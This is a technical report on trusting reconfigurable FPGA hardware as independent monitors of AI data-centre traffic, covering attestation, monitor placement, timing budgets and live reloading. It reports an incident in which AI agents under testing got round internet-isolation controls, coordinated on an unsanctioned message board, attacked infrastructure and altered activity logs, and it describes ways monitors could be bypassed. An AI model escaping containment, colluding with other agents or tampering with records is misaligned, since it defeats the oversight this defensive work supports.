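# Trusting reconfigurable FPGA hardware for monitoring and safety functions in AI data centres

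## Reconfigurable chips in an AI data centre and the question of trust

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the owner can change after it leaves the factory. Cloud companies have put FPGAs in their servers since at least 2015, mainly on the cards that connect a server to the network and to storage. Because an AI data centre moves its data through these cards, they could host a monitor, a circuit that records or limits what the machines do without relying on the servers' own software. FPGAs are already used on a very large scale, but using them to oversee AI work on behalf of an outside party has so far not gone beyond proposals and laboratory prototypes. One difficulty is that anyone who can load a monitor into an FPGA can also replace it with something else.

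### What an FPGA is

A processor has fixed circuits that carry out a list of instructions, and a programmer changes its behaviour by changing the list. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) has circuits designed for one job that can't be changed after manufacture. The user of an FPGA decides what its circuits are. *On the Security Challenges and Risks of Multi-Tenant FPGAs in the Cloud* (Zeitouni, Dessouky and Sadeghi, 2020) describes three main components, which are configurable logic blocks, configurable wiring between them, and input/output blocks that lead off the chip. The logic blocks contain look-up tables, which are tiny memories holding one output bit for each combination of input bits. Changing the entries in a two-input table from 0, 0, 0, 1 to 0, 1, 1, 1 turns it from an AND gate into an OR gate. A current data-centre card, AMD's Alveo V80, has more than 2.5 million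 look-up tables and 800 gigabits per second of networking, according to *Coyote v2* (Ramhorst, Dann and colleagues, 2025).

Because its wiring is programmable, an FPGA needs more area and power than an ASIC for the same function and runs it more slowly. Microsoft's network engineers accepted these drawbacks. They argue in *Azure SmartNIC* that ASICs were not programmable enough for their networking work, and that processor cores on the card did not scale, especially on single network flows.

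An engineer designs an FPGA circuit by describing it in a hardware description language. One tool translates the description into a network of gates, another assigns each gate to a place on the chip and routes the wires, and a final step produces the bitstream, the binary file that configures the FPGA. An auditor who has read only the engineer's description has therefore not examined the bitstream itself.

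Most data-centre FPGAs lose their configuration when the power goes off, so they reload their bitstream at each start from a separate non-volatile memory chip on the board. This memory is one configuration path, meaning any route by which a bitstream can reach the FPGA. Other paths include the board's debug port and internal ports that circuits already on the FPGA can use, and locking one path leaves the others open.

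Partial reconfiguration makes FPGAs attractive to cloud companies. The designer divides the chip into a static part and one or more reconfigurable regions, and a partial bitstream replaces the circuit in one region while the rest of the chip keeps running. The static part usually holds the shell, which handles the connections to the network, memory and host server. Shells exist because this infrastructure takes up most of the work on an FPGA project, about 75% of development effort according to a finding cited by Ramhorst and colleagues.

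The shell matters at least as much to a monitor as the region where the monitor sits. Liao, Wu and colleagues describe the usual arrangement in *SNO*, a design for protecting customers' functions on FPGA network cards. The cloud provider controls the shell, the customer controls the swappable part, and every packet passes through the shell. The shell compares packet headers with a set of rules, sends matching packets to the loaded function and sends the rest to ordinary software on the host. A monitor in the swappable part would therefore receive only what the shell passes on. Someone who altered the rules could stop packets from reaching the monitor without changing the monitor itself, which would still be correctly identified.

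Much of the "static" shell can be replaceable too, because the designer decides how much of the chip is fixed. In Coyote v2, an open-source shell from ETH Zurich, the network and memory services can be replaced while the card is running, and the part that stays in place is little more than a link to the host.

### The cluster, and the FPGAs already in it

An AI cluster consists of accelerators (chips such as GPUs that do the arithmetic of training and running models), the servers that host them, network cards, switches that connect the cards, and storage for data and model weights. In Microsoft's Maia 200 system, each tray holds four directly linked accelerators, and an Ethernet network connects the trays into clusters of up to 6,144 accelerators, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft introduces AI accelerator for US Azure customers*. Engineers call traffic between the data centre and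 the outside world, such as a model's answers to users, north-south. They call traffic between machines inside the data centre, such as intermediate results exchanged during training, east-west. Some east-west traffic never reaches a switch, because neighbouring accelerators, such as those on a Maia tray, can exchange data over direct links.

FPGAs sit mostly on the network and storage cards. Microsoft reports that it had put FPGA-based SmartNICs, which are network cards that can process traffic themselves, into all new Azure servers since late 2015, in a fleet of more than a million hosts (as of 2018). Its present system, Azure Boost, moves storage work from the server's processor to an FPGA, and Microsoft has said that every new series of Azure virtual machines will benefit from it, including those for specialised AI clusters. Alibaba and Baidu also run FPGAs in production. Amazon uses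 them too, and rents them to customers, who load their own designs.

These deployments do the provider's or the customer's own work (storage, networking, faster computation), and none of them is evidence that an outside party can rely on what the chip does. Not every SmartNIC contains an FPGA, either. According to Express Computer's *Microsoft to deploy AMD's next-generation AI infrastructure on Azure*, Microsoft is expanding its use of AMD's Pensando cards and tying them into Azure Boost. *SCENIC* (Ramhorst, Heer and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open FPGA network card, describes commercial cards of this kind as more constrained than an FPGA in what a user can program. Anyone who plans to put a monitor in a cluster's SmartNICs first has to find out whether they contain FPGAs.

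### Why a monitor outside the servers' software

An intruder with administrator rights on a server can stop the monitoring software that runs there, feed it false data or edit its records. Monitoring circuits on a separate FPGA card avoid this, provided the server cannot reconfigure the card. The survey *Security of Cloud FPGAs* (Jin, 2020) proposed using FPGAs as security monitors that check a processor's behaviour from outside, for users who have reason not to trust the processor.

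An incident in July 2026 made the concern concrete for AI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents helped one another through an unsanctioned message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents changed activity logs they could reach, but the investigators saw no successful change to the master record.

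A hardware monitor would not necessarily have stopped them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them, and OpenAI itself says one of its teams had noticed forbidden internet access in late May. A better sensor does little for an organisation that does not act on the signals it already has. The incident supports the narrower claims that AI agents now sometimes try to alter the records of their own conduct and that it matters where those records are kept.

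The other motive is to verify compliance with rules on computation. Governments have begun to attach duties to the amount of computation used to train a model; the European Union's AI Act, for instance, sets a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the rules and practice of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all three relied on figures that developers report about themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. Aarne, in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, calls the missing property verifiability: the ability of an operator or user to make claims about a data centre that third parties can check. In Aarne's account, the building blocks exist, but as a patchwork without common standards. Verification has to work even if the operator is dishonest,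 and an operator who owns the building and holds the administrator passwords is much harder to guard against than an agent in a sandbox.

### Four cryptographic tools

Nearly every scheme for trusting an FPGA combines the same few tools.

- A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. The hash of a bitstream or of firmware, used to identify what a device has loaded, is a measurement.
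- A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given message and that anybody can check with the matching public key.
- A message authentication code is a tag computed from a message and a secret key that sender and receiver share. It proves to the receiver that the message is intact and came from a holder of the key.
- A nonce is a number used only once. A checker sends a fresh one with each question and expects it back in the signed answer, so that nobody can replay an old answer.

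Audit evidence that has to convince anyone other than the two parties to a connection needs signatures rather than authentication codes. Both parties hold the key to an authentication code, so either could have made the tag, and an outsider cannot tell which one did.

### The parties and their fears

Research on FPGA security long focused on single devices and on keeping their configurations secret and unaltered, as *Secure Aggregate Encryption with Identity-Based Authentication for Multi-Vendor FPGA Cloud Deployment* (2026) notes. Cloud use adds shared resources, remote loading and more parties. Five of these parties matter for a monitor, and their interests conflict.

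The operator runs the data centre and physically holds the hardware. It fears that customers will load harmful circuits, which can disturb neighbouring circuits through the shared power supply and damage the operator's equipment. It also depends on the chip maker for debug ports, built-in cryptography and design tools that it cannot fully inspect. An auditor's device may expose model weights or customers' data if it can read a cluster's traffic, and may halt the cluster if it can block traffic.

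The cloud customer distrusts the operator. Liao and colleagues assume a provider that follows the agreed protocols but may read any data that passes through its shell, and they observe that customers often trust the hardware vendor more because it has a reputation to protect. Their remedy, tested on a prototype, encrypts and authenticates all data between the customer's function and the shell, and adds less than 96 nanoseconds of delay. The encryption would also hide the data from a monitor in the operator's shell, which could then observe little more than the data's volume and timing.

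The auditor is the outside party whom the monitoring must convince, and usually depends on the operator for access and data. To investigate the July incident, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total and relied on data sets that OpenAI supplied. The scope they agreed with OpenAI left out the effectiveness of its safeguards. OpenAI cooperated, and Greenblatt thanks the company for it. An auditor who expects less goodwill must consider that the operator might show a genuine monitor on one card while a thousand others run something different, or remove the monitor after the visit.

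The chip maker is the root of trust, which means everyone else has to assume that its chips behave correctly. It builds in the cryptography and often the first keys. The maker worries that these secrets will leak, while the other parties worry about what it may have left in the chip. For example, Zeitouni and colleagues describe a factory test mode in Microsemi's FPGAs that allows a user's design to be read out. Microsemi disables the mode before shipping, but factory passcodes can enable it again. Like Liao and colleagues, Zeitouni and colleagues nonetheless assume an honest manufacturer, and they call trust in the fabrication plants a fundamental assumption that one has to make. That assumption is probably fair between a company and its regulator, but two rival states may not find any manufacturer that both trust.

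The last party is the designer of the monitor, who may be a separate firm and does not want its design copied. Encrypting the bitstream prevents copying, but an operator who loads an encrypted file has no guarantee that it is free of malicious circuits. Some proposals have a trusted authority hold the keys, but Zeitouni and colleagues say of one such scheme that this merely transfers the problem from the provider to the authority.

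### Updating and replacing are the same act

Microsoft's documentation of Azure Boost presents the ability to update FPGA hardware across the company's fleet as a benefit. A monitor would benefit too, because protocols change, new kinds of workload appear, and someone will find a bug. If the monitor were built as an ASIC, its logic could not be replaced, but it could not be repaired either. An FPGA, however, loads a new bitstream in the same way whether the bitstream corrects the monitor or removes it. *Hardware-Accelerated Line-Rate Bitstream Screening for Secure FPGA Reconfiguration* (2026) concludes more generally that flexibility itself creates a security boundary, because a tampered bitstream can carry hidden circuits that leak data or manipulate an AI model's output.

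The obvious safeguard is to make the chip accept only signed bitstreams, which the leading manufacturers support. The protection this gives depends on whose key the chip checks. On AMD's UltraScale devices (formerly Xilinx), for example, authentication relies on a hash of the public key burned into one-time fuses. If the operator burns in its own key, the check keeps out intruders and rogue customers, but it doesn't address an auditor's concerns, because the operator can still sign whatever it likes. Azure Boost uses this model. Microsoft verifies that only code it has approved and signed runs on the card's processor system, and a separate security chip called Cerberus serves as the root of trust.

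Signatures also protect only the loading paths that check them. Zeitouni and colleagues describe an attack in which an intruder bypasses the component that manages reconfiguration and loads an unregistered bitstream. Because partial reconfiguration leaves the rest of the chip running, a swap need not cause a noticeable outage. An operator could remove the monitor on Monday night and restore it before an inspection on Tuesday.

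A monitoring layer that an outsider can rely on therefore has to establish four things.

1. The right device: the answers come from a genuine chip installed on the link in question, and not from a software imitation or a spare card on a bench. This requires a secret unique to each chip and some evidence of where the chip is.
2. The right design: the shell and the monitor now in the chip are the ones the parties agreed on. Remote attestation, in which a device signs a fresh statement of its identity and measurements, addresses this.
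3. A complete history: no other design was loaded between two checks. This calls for a reconfiguration log that the operator cannot shorten or rewrite unnoticed. Ansari argues that hardware for AI governance should aim at such tamper-evidence, as nuclear inspections do, and not at devices that nobody can break.
4. A sound design: the agreed circuit does what its designer claims and contains nothing else. A hash cannot help here, because a monitor with a back door has a perfectly stable measurement, and a faultless log will record each time that somebody loaded it.

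## Choosing what to monitor and where: network cards, switches and storage

A monitor is worth protecting only if its records help an auditor answer a question. Five functions recur in the proposals and products: counting traffic, recording which machines exchanged data, hashing traffic, searching it for patterns, and logging reads of model files. They need very different amounts of access to the data, and an operator could defeat some of them much more easily than others.

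### What each function can tell an auditor

The simplest monitor adds up the bytes and packets that leave a machine. The total can help show whether a cluster is taking part in a larger training run, or whether somebody is copying out a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes putting chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside the group and a very slow connection to the outside. The slow connection could carry the text of a model's answers but would be too slow for gradients, the corrections that machines exchange when they train a model together. For a model with 671 billion parameters, a full set of gradients at two bytes per parameter is about 1.3 terabytes, and sending it once would fill a 200 Gb/s link for 54 seconds. A streamed answer needs only about 200 bytes of packaging per token (a word or part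 of a word), according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026).

The weights of the same model also take up 1.3 terabytes, so a theft at full speed would stand out. But a thief using 1% of the link could take them in an hour and a half, and a byte counter can't distinguish weights from customers' images. Developers can also compress gradients, and Scher and Thiergart list progress in distributed training among the core difficulties of verification. Counting bytes therefore works best for checking a strict declared limit and shows little on a link that is normally busy.

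A flow record gives the time, source, destination, size and duration of an exchange between two machines, but not its content. In *LLMPrism*, Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that these records reveal a good deal about training on a production platform, where their system has run since October 2024.

1. It groups the GPUs that exchange traffic, because GPUs working on different training jobs don't communicate.
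2. It works out how each job divides its work. In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds some of the model's layers and passes results on, which produces flows of one size. In data parallelism, each machine holds a copy of the model and the copies synchronise after every training step, which produces flows of several sizes.
3. It finds the boundaries between training steps from the gaps between bursts of traffic.

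The system used one minute of records to find 19 jobs on 2,880 GPUs. It also classified every connection correctly in five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each. In another test, it reconstructed a job's timing to within 0.3%.

An auditor could compare such records with the operator's declared list of training jobs. However, Jiang and colleagues built the system to find faults, and they tested it on jobs from internal users who had no reason to hide anything. They did not test it against dummy traffic or altered message sizes, or test whether it could tell training from inference (running a finished model). Ordinary switches supplied the records, so the system needed no FPGA. The reason to use one here would be to make the records where the operator's switch software cannot edit them.

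Neither counts nor flow records show what somebody sent. Storing all the traffic is hardly practical, because a device copying data at 100 gigabytes per second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore expect any such scheme to need random sampling or real-time processing. One form of real-time processing is hashing, in which the auditor keeps a 32-byte hash of each packet and the operator keeps the data. If the auditor later asks for a packet, the operator has to produce data that match the hash. Cankaya and colleagues propose doing this for everything that enters or leaves a data centre.

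A matching hash proves that the operator presented the data that crossed the link, but the auditor still has to find out what computation produced the data. Baker and colleagues say that no one has yet solved the problem of showing from captured traffic that a cluster ran only the declared code.

A pattern matcher compares packets with a list of rules, for example to find traffic to a forbidden address or a copy of a known file. AMD's *Adaptive SmartNICs for Future Data Center Architectures* (2023) describes FPGA cards on which one circuit selects part of the traffic for anomaly detection while others collect statistics from packet headers. These are vendor claims, which the paper presents as goals rather than guarantees. Encryption defeats rules about content but not rules about addresses. Compressing a file also changes its pattern, so content matching is better suited to catching careless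 users and known malware than to catching an operator who is trying to hide something.

A log of file reads can show which model a server loaded and when. But a drive handles numbered blocks of data, so a monitor beside it has to work out which file a block belongs to and cannot directly tell which program requested it. NVIDIA claims that software on its BlueField-4 network processors solves this. One program identifies the processes running on the server by reading the server's memory, and another intercepts each request to open, read or write a file and checks it against a policy. An operator who controls the server's operating system might still be able to put false information in that memory. In *Part II* of a report on hardware for verifying AI rules, Petrie and Aarne (2025) warn of a related attack, in which a sophisticated actor fakes the data a device receives when it reads an accelerator's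 memory through the server's internal connections.

Even an accurate log of reads is of limited use, because once a server has loaded the weights into its accelerators, it can answer millions of requests without reading the file again.

### Three places for a monitor

The network card is closest to the computation, and a monitor there has access to everything that its server sends or receives through the card. Petrie and Aarne consider modifying the card promising, partly because third parties might be able to do it without the accelerator's manufacturer. A monitor could also go into a free expansion slot. Trays in NVIDIA's NVL72 system, for example, have eight slots for drives, some of which may be empty. Petrie and Aarne suggest that extra costs of 1–2% would be tolerable in typical scenarios, and perhaps 5% if regulations required the hardware. They also point out that an attacker can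 separate an added part from the accelerator more easily than a built-in one.

Monitoring at the network cards takes many devices. A full Maia 200 cluster has 6,144 accelerators in 1,536 trays, and even one unmonitored card lets a server send traffic unobserved.

A switch carries the traffic of many servers, so monitoring at switches would require fewer devices. FPGA switches are already on sale. Arista's *7130LBR Series Layer 1 Application+ Switch* data sheet lists two FPGAs for applications, port mirroring, precise time stamps, and a component that copies signals between ports with a delay of as little as 6 nanoseconds. The FPGAs sit beside an ordinary Broadcom switching chip, and Arista offers a development kit that lets buyers load their own circuits onto switches of the same family. All of these details come from the vendor.

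The switch's main drawback for AI work is its speed. Its 96 lanes carry 10 Gb/s each, or 960 Gb/s in total, which is less than five network cards can send at 200 Gb/s each. It would suit a management network or a slow outside link, but not the network that joins the accelerators. Other switches use FPGAs for narrower purposes. Juniper's *QFX5130 Line of Switches Datasheet* describes an FPGA that time-stamps the packets used to synchronise clocks. A switch may therefore contain an FPGA without passing ordinary traffic through it.

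Monitoring only the links to the outside world would require the fewest devices. Cankaya and colleagues give 100 Gb/s as a typical speed for one such link, and they expect a large site to spread the monitoring over several devices, perhaps one for each group of a few thousand accelerators. But a monitor there would record nothing of a secret training run until somebody tried to send out the results. Most traffic never reaches these links. AMD estimates that in most data centres, traffic between machines inside (east-west) is three to five times the traffic entering or leaving (north-south), although this is a vendor's estimate and predates today's AI clusters.

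A monitor on the storage path could record when servers load weights and data sets, and when they save checkpoints, the snapshots that a training run writes periodically. Large writes at regular intervals would be a sign of training. The FPGAs on Microsoft's Azure Boost cards already sit on this path, but using them to monitor for an outside auditor would be new.

Monitoring at network cards, switches and storage does not cover the direct links between accelerators inside a server. Jiang and colleagues had this problem with tensor parallelism, which splits single operations across GPUs and exchanges so much data that it normally stays within one machine. Their switches recorded none of that traffic, so they had to fill in the missing connections from a map of which GPUs shared a server. Baker and colleagues say that tapping the direct links would be very difficult because they carry terabytes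 per second and NVIDIA's version, NVLink, is proprietary. Links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes per second and follow more open specifications. As manufacturers link more accelerators directly, larger jobs can run without sending intermediate results over the network.

Encryption is the other large gap, and its effect depends on where it starts and ends. If a program on the server encrypts its data, a monitor on the card, in the switch or on the drive receives only ciphertext. If the card encrypts the data, a monitor can sit just before that step. A gateway inside the data centre usually removes the outer encryption from internet traffic, so Cankaya and colleagues would place their device right behind it. Where internal traffic stays encrypted, they would hash the ciphertext and have the operator store the keys for later. Baker and colleagues discuss a similar disclosure of keys,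 or running the accelerators without their encrypted mode in normal operation. The second option removes a protection that customers may have paid for.

| | Network card | Switch or outside link | Storage path |
|---|---|---|---|
| What passes through | All traffic of one server through that card | Traffic of many servers; on outside links, everything that enters or leaves | Weights, data sets and checkpoints |
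| What stays invisible | Direct links between accelerators; the server's other cards | Direct links between accelerators; traffic on other routes | Anything already in memory, including loaded weights |
| If the server encrypts | Sizes, times and addresses remain | Sizes, times and addresses remain | Sizes, times and block numbers remain |
| Speed | 200 Gb/s in a laboratory FPGA card | 10 Gb/s per lane in Arista's FPGA switch; about 100 Gb/s on a typical outside link | The speed of the drives |
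| Devices for 1,536 trays | At least 1,536 | One per link or group of links | One per storage server or drive group |
| State of FPGA hardware | Deployed for operators' own work | On sale | Deployed for operators' own work |

Monitoring at the network card gives the most detail about each device, and monitoring the outside links gives the widest coverage for the money. An auditor worried mainly about stolen weights or undeclared services can start with the outside links. Checking what kind of training a cluster does requires monitoring east-west traffic, either at the cards or with FPGA switches much faster than Arista's.

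### SCENIC, an open FPGA network card

SCENIC shows in detail what such a card can hold. Ramhorst and colleagues built it on the open-source Coyote v2 shell and published the design. They ran it at 100 Gb/s on older AMD cards and 200 Gb/s on the Alveo V80.

A packet arriving at the SCENIC network card first passes through an Ethernet block, which turns the signal into data. A filter then sends packets that use TCP, the ordinary internet protocol for reliable connections, to one hardware circuit and remote direct memory access (RDMA) packets to another. RDMA lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving the other machine's processor. The two circuits strip off the packets' headers. All other packets take a slower path to the server's Linux system, so ordinary programs can use SCENIC like any other network card.

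The two circuits pass the remaining data to a stream computation unit, which holds a circuit that the user chooses. A card can have up to 16 of these units, and an identifying number on each connection determines which one receives its data. From there, the data can go to the server's memory, a GPU or a solid-state drive (SSD). Outgoing data travel the other way.

In this layout, applications can choose which unit handles their RDMA connections, so a monitor in one unit would miss traffic steered to another. To cover the whole card, the monitor has to sit where all the outgoing paths join, just before the Ethernet block. SCENIC's own flow monitor runs in a stream unit instead, but the source code is open, so an engineer could add a circuit where the paths join.

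The V80 also contains four Arm processor cores, two for general software and two for real-time tasks, which sit outside the data path. A core needs about 0.3 microseconds to read one value from a stream unit, and an alert from a unit reaches a core in about 0.2 microseconds. The cores are therefore suited to collecting totals and changing rules, and SCENIC uses them this way in a traffic firewall.

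The card can also write to an SSD without using the server's processor, because the FPGA contains its own drive controller. In a test on the 100 Gb/s U55C card, SCENIC took TCP data from the network and wrote it straight to a drive. A 4-kilobyte write took 25.6 microseconds, compared with 72.4 for a server with a conventional network card, and throughput was 1.27 to 1.47 times the server's best. A monitor could use this to store its records without passing them through software that an intruder on the server controls.

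All of this leaves most of the chip free, as the resource figures from Ramhorst and colleagues show.

| Share of the chip used | V80 | U250 | U55C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up tables | 11.5% | 22.5% | 28.8% |
| Registers | 12.5% | 19.7% | 25.8% |
| Block memory | 17.1% | 18.8% | 25.2% |

On the V80, about 2.2 million look-up tables remain for other circuits. This figure is for the basic design with the RDMA circuit and one stream unit. Adding the optional TCP circuit, more units or access to drives would leave fewer.

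SCENIC is still a laboratory prototype. Its developers tested it in a research cluster donated by AMD, which also paid for part of the work. For RDMA traffic, the card filled the available bandwidth and matched commercial network cards, though with slightly longer delays. Transfers to and from NVIDIA GPUs were slower than expected, which the developers attribute partly to the test machine's configuration.

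### How much time a monitor has

At 200 Gb/s, a full-size RDMA packet of 4,178 bytes occupies the link for

4,178 × 8 bits ÷ (200 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits per second) ≈ 167 nanoseconds.

SCENIC's circuits run at 391 MHz, so a new packet arrives about every 65 clock cycles (167 nanoseconds). Processing a packet can take longer than that, because an FPGA can work on many packets at once, each at a different stage, as on an assembly line.

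Hashing shows why the distinction matters. SHA-256, a common standard hash, divides data into 64-byte blocks and puts each through 64 rounds of computation. Each block needs the result of the previous one, so a circuit cannot process the blocks of one packet in parallel. A packet with 4,096 bytes of data makes 65 blocks, including the required padding. At one round per clock cycle, this takes 65 × 64 = 4,160 cycles, or 10.6 microseconds, about 64 times the budget. A pipeline with 64 stages, each holding a block from a different packet, would accept one block per cycle and average 65 cycles per packet, just fast enough to keep up. If the pipeline works on a copy of the traffic, the hashing doesn't delay the packets.

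Small packets are harder to monitor because they leave less time to count each one. The smallest Ethernet packet takes up 84 bytes on the link, including the compulsory gap before the next packet, which leaves 3.4 nanoseconds, or 1.3 clock cycles, to count it. A counter that needed two cycles to update its total would miss packets. An operator could send a stream of tiny packets on purpose, so a monitor that can handle only average traffic isn't good enough.

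A processor core has the same amount of time per packet but performs its steps one at a time. A 2 GHz core would have about 330 cycles for a full-size packet and fewer than seven for the smallest. Ramhorst and colleagues conclude that a time limit of 167 nanoseconds effectively rules out embedded processors for congestion control, which adjusts how fast a card sends data. A single core that had to hash every packet would face the same limit.

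### FPGA or data processing unit

Many of the network cards in AI clusters contain a data processing unit (DPU) instead of an FPGA. A DPU is a chip that combines fixed circuits for common network tasks with programmable processor cores. The best-known families are NVIDIA's BlueField and AMD's Pensando. Both are already where a monitor needs to be, so an FPGA has to offer something they don't.

BlueField-3 and Pensando's Elba chip reach two times 200 Gb/s, the speed SCENIC's developers hope to reach in future, so raw speed doesn't distinguish these chips from SCENIC. NVIDIA claims that the newer BlueField-4 can enforce network and file rules at up to 800 Gb/s, but its announcement gives no supporting measurements.

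An FPGA has the advantage over a DPU on tasks that the DPU's maker did not foresee. A DPU is fast when the work fits its fixed circuits or a limited kind of programmable pipeline. Other work goes to its processor cores, and Ramhorst and colleagues report that BlueField-3 cannot run user-written congestion control on every packet at full speed. They did not test this themselves. Their measurements compare SCENIC with conventional network cards from Mellanox and Broadcom, while their comparison with DPUs relies on published specifications and other people's research and covers nothing newer than BlueField-3.

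Programming an FPGA takes more effort than programming a DPU, whose Arm cores run ordinary software. Hardware description languages require considerable expertise. Tools that generate circuits from C++-like code can cut development time by up to 75%, though the resulting circuit is often larger.

Commercial DPUs are closed products, whereas anyone can inspect and change SCENIC's source code. Petrie and Aarne want monitoring hardware to be open source so that outsiders can check it for back doors. SCENIC's design is open, but the chip it runs on, the chip's built-in Ethernet and data-transfer blocks, and AMD's tools are not open in the same way.

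DPUs are clearly the more mature option. NVIDIA says that BlueField-4 is part of every compute and storage system in its Vera Rubin platform, and that security software on the chip keeps working if an intruder takes over the server. That claim does not cover an operator who also administers the BlueField chip. SCENIC's developers had to write much of the basic infrastructure for AMD's V80 card themselves, because it came without a complete shell. MangoBoost's BoostX, a commercial FPGA card, falls between the two. The company says it supports up to 400 Gb/s and accepts users' circuits, but Ramhorst and colleagues caution that some of the features may not match the shipped product.

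An operator that already has DPUs gains little from adding FPGAs to count traffic, keep flow records or apply rules about addresses. The main reasons to add an FPGA are to process every packet in an unusual way, such as hashing it in a format agreed with an auditor, and to make the design open to inspection.

### The running example

The following sections use one example, a monitor that counts and hashes outbound traffic on a single 200 Gb/s card. The card is a V80 running SCENIC in one server of an AI cluster. The monitor has its own reconfigurable region just before the Ethernet block, where it receives a copy of every packet the server sends through the card. The monitor is hypothetical, but most of the parts around it exist in SCENIC.

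For each packet, the monitor adds the full length to a running total and computes a SHA-256 hash of the payload. It leaves the headers out of the hash because the card generates many of them itself, and the operator would have no stored copy to compare them with. Cankaya and colleagues point out that a sender can hide messages in header fields and padding, and a payload hash would not detect these. If the monitor does not recognise a packet's format, it hashes the whole packet.

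Once a second, an Arm core collects a record of the time, the number of packets, the number of bytes, one combined hash of all the packet hashes from that second, and the number of packets the monitor failed to hash. The last number should always be zero. The pipeline has so little time to spare that, without this count, an operator could overload the hasher unnoticed. The card then writes the record to an attached SSD. The hashing pipeline and its connection to the Arm core would be new work. SCENIC reports measurements of the path to the drive on the U55C, not the V80.

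Combining the hashes keeps the records small. At full load with full-size packets, the card sends about 6 million packets a second, and their separate hashes would fill 16.5 terabytes a day. The one-second records take up less than 10 megabytes a day. But to check any packet, the auditor needs the hashes of every packet sent in the same second, so the operator has to keep the separate hashes or recompute them from the stored data.

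With these records, an auditor can establish how much data left through this card and whether the operator later presents the same data. The monitor can't interpret or block the data, and if the server encrypts its traffic, the monitor hashes the ciphertext. It doesn't record data that leave through another card or travel over a direct link between accelerators. The scheme also requires the operator to keep the traffic itself, about 2 petabytes at full load for each day the auditor may ask about.

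## Loading and replacing a monitor while the cluster runs

Suppose the cluster in the running example adopts a new packet format. The monitor falls back on hashing whole packets, and the operator can't match those hashes with its stored data. Engineers write a corrected monitor and want to install it without interrupting the server's work. Partial reconfiguration makes this possible, but packets can leave the card unrecorded while the new circuit loads.

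### The procedure

Chip makers' manuals, the Linux kernel and research prototypes each cover part of the procedure for loading and replacing FPGA designs. Combining them for a monitor gives nine steps.

1. Authorise the load. Somebody with the right to do so approves one bitstream for one region of one card. On the FPGA servers that Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out, every loading command needs administrator rights, according to the guide *Amazon FPGA Image (AFI) Management Tools*. A refusal produces an error message and leaves the old monitor running. A load under a stolen password is a worse fault, because from outside it looks like any other update.
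2. Fetch the bitstream. The loading software reads the file from a disk or over the network and copies it into memory. A failure looks like a command that hangs or times out. The old monitor is still running, so the fault costs only time.
3. Check the bitstream. The loader verifies the signature and confirms that the circuit fits the shell. Amazon's images, which AWS's *Amazon FPGA Images (AFIs) Guide* describes as compiled, encrypted and signed, also have to match the version of the shell. A rejected file produces an error. If a circuit for a different shell slips through, its connections may not line up, and the monitor would appear dead or report nonsense.
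4. Drain or divert the traffic. Khazraee, Forencich and colleagues (2022), in *Rosebud*, describe an FPGA framework for devices that inspect traffic. Its software stops sending packets to the unit due for replacement and waits until the packets inside have left. If one gets stuck, the load hangs and the unit's packet counter stands still. The example's monitor receives only copies, so there is nothing to divert, but the Arm core has to collect the last record before the load erases the totals. If it doesn't, part of a second is missing from the records.
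5. Isolate the region. Nobody can predict what a half-loaded circuit will output, so the shell has to ignore it, as AMD's *Decoupling Functionality* (2026) explains. Designers usually put a register with an enable signal, or a two-way switch, on each output. Transfers in progress also need a clean end, because an unfinished one could deadlock the system, according to Xilinx's *Dfxasm Standalone Driver*. From outside, a fault here looks like a frozen card or a burst of random data.
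6. Write the partial bitstream. A damaged full bitstream never starts, but a damaged partial one can become active because the chip is already running. AMD's *Partial BIT File Integrity* (2025) warns that it could damage the FPGA if it ran for long. The chip signals the fault by pulling a pin low and setting an error flag.
7. Reset the new circuit. Without a reset, the monitor could start with leftover values, and the first record would show an absurd total. AMD's UltraScale and UltraScale+ chips always perform this reset, according to AMD's *Dynamic Function eXchange Checklist for UltraScale and UltraScale Device Designs*. The V80 belongs to a newer family, so its designer has to confirm the behaviour separately.
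8. Test it. While the region is still cut off from live traffic, the shell feeds it packets whose hashes the engineers already know. A wrong hash is easy to spot. A monitor that fails only on a kind of packet missing from the test would look healthy.
9. Reconnect it. If this step fails, the monitor reports zero packets while the network port's own counter keeps rising.

Linux automates the middle of this sequence. The Linux kernel documentation's *In-kernel API for FPGA Programming* describes a routine that locks the region so that two programs can't load it at once, disables the "bridges" (the isolating circuits), programs the FPGA, re-enables the bridges and releases the locks. The routine reconnects the region straight after programming, so an engineer who wants to test the monitor first has to add that step.

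The checksums in step 6 normally reveal an error only after the damaged data have loaded. Designers can add a check for each frame, the small unit in which the chip stores its configuration. The chip then rejects a damaged frame, and the rest of the design keeps working while the software tries again or loads an older version. The added checks make an uncompressed file 4–5% larger. They protect only against accidental damage, because anyone who alters a bitstream on purpose can compute new checksums.

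A damaged file can also harm the shell, since the shell's wires may run through the region. AMD considers this very unlikely but says the only completely safe recovery is to load a new full bitstream, which resets the whole chip and cuts the server's network connection.

### How long a reload takes

The time needed to write a bitstream is its size divided by the speed of the configuration path. According to *LUTstructions* (2026), AMD's internal configuration port accepts 32 bits at a time and has a limit of 100 MHz, which gives 400 MB/s. Fuchs, Krause and colleagues note in *Cross-Chip Partial Reconfiguration for the Initialisation of Modular and Scalable Heterogeneous Systems* (2024) that engineers have reached 800 MB/s by running the port at twice its normal clock speed.

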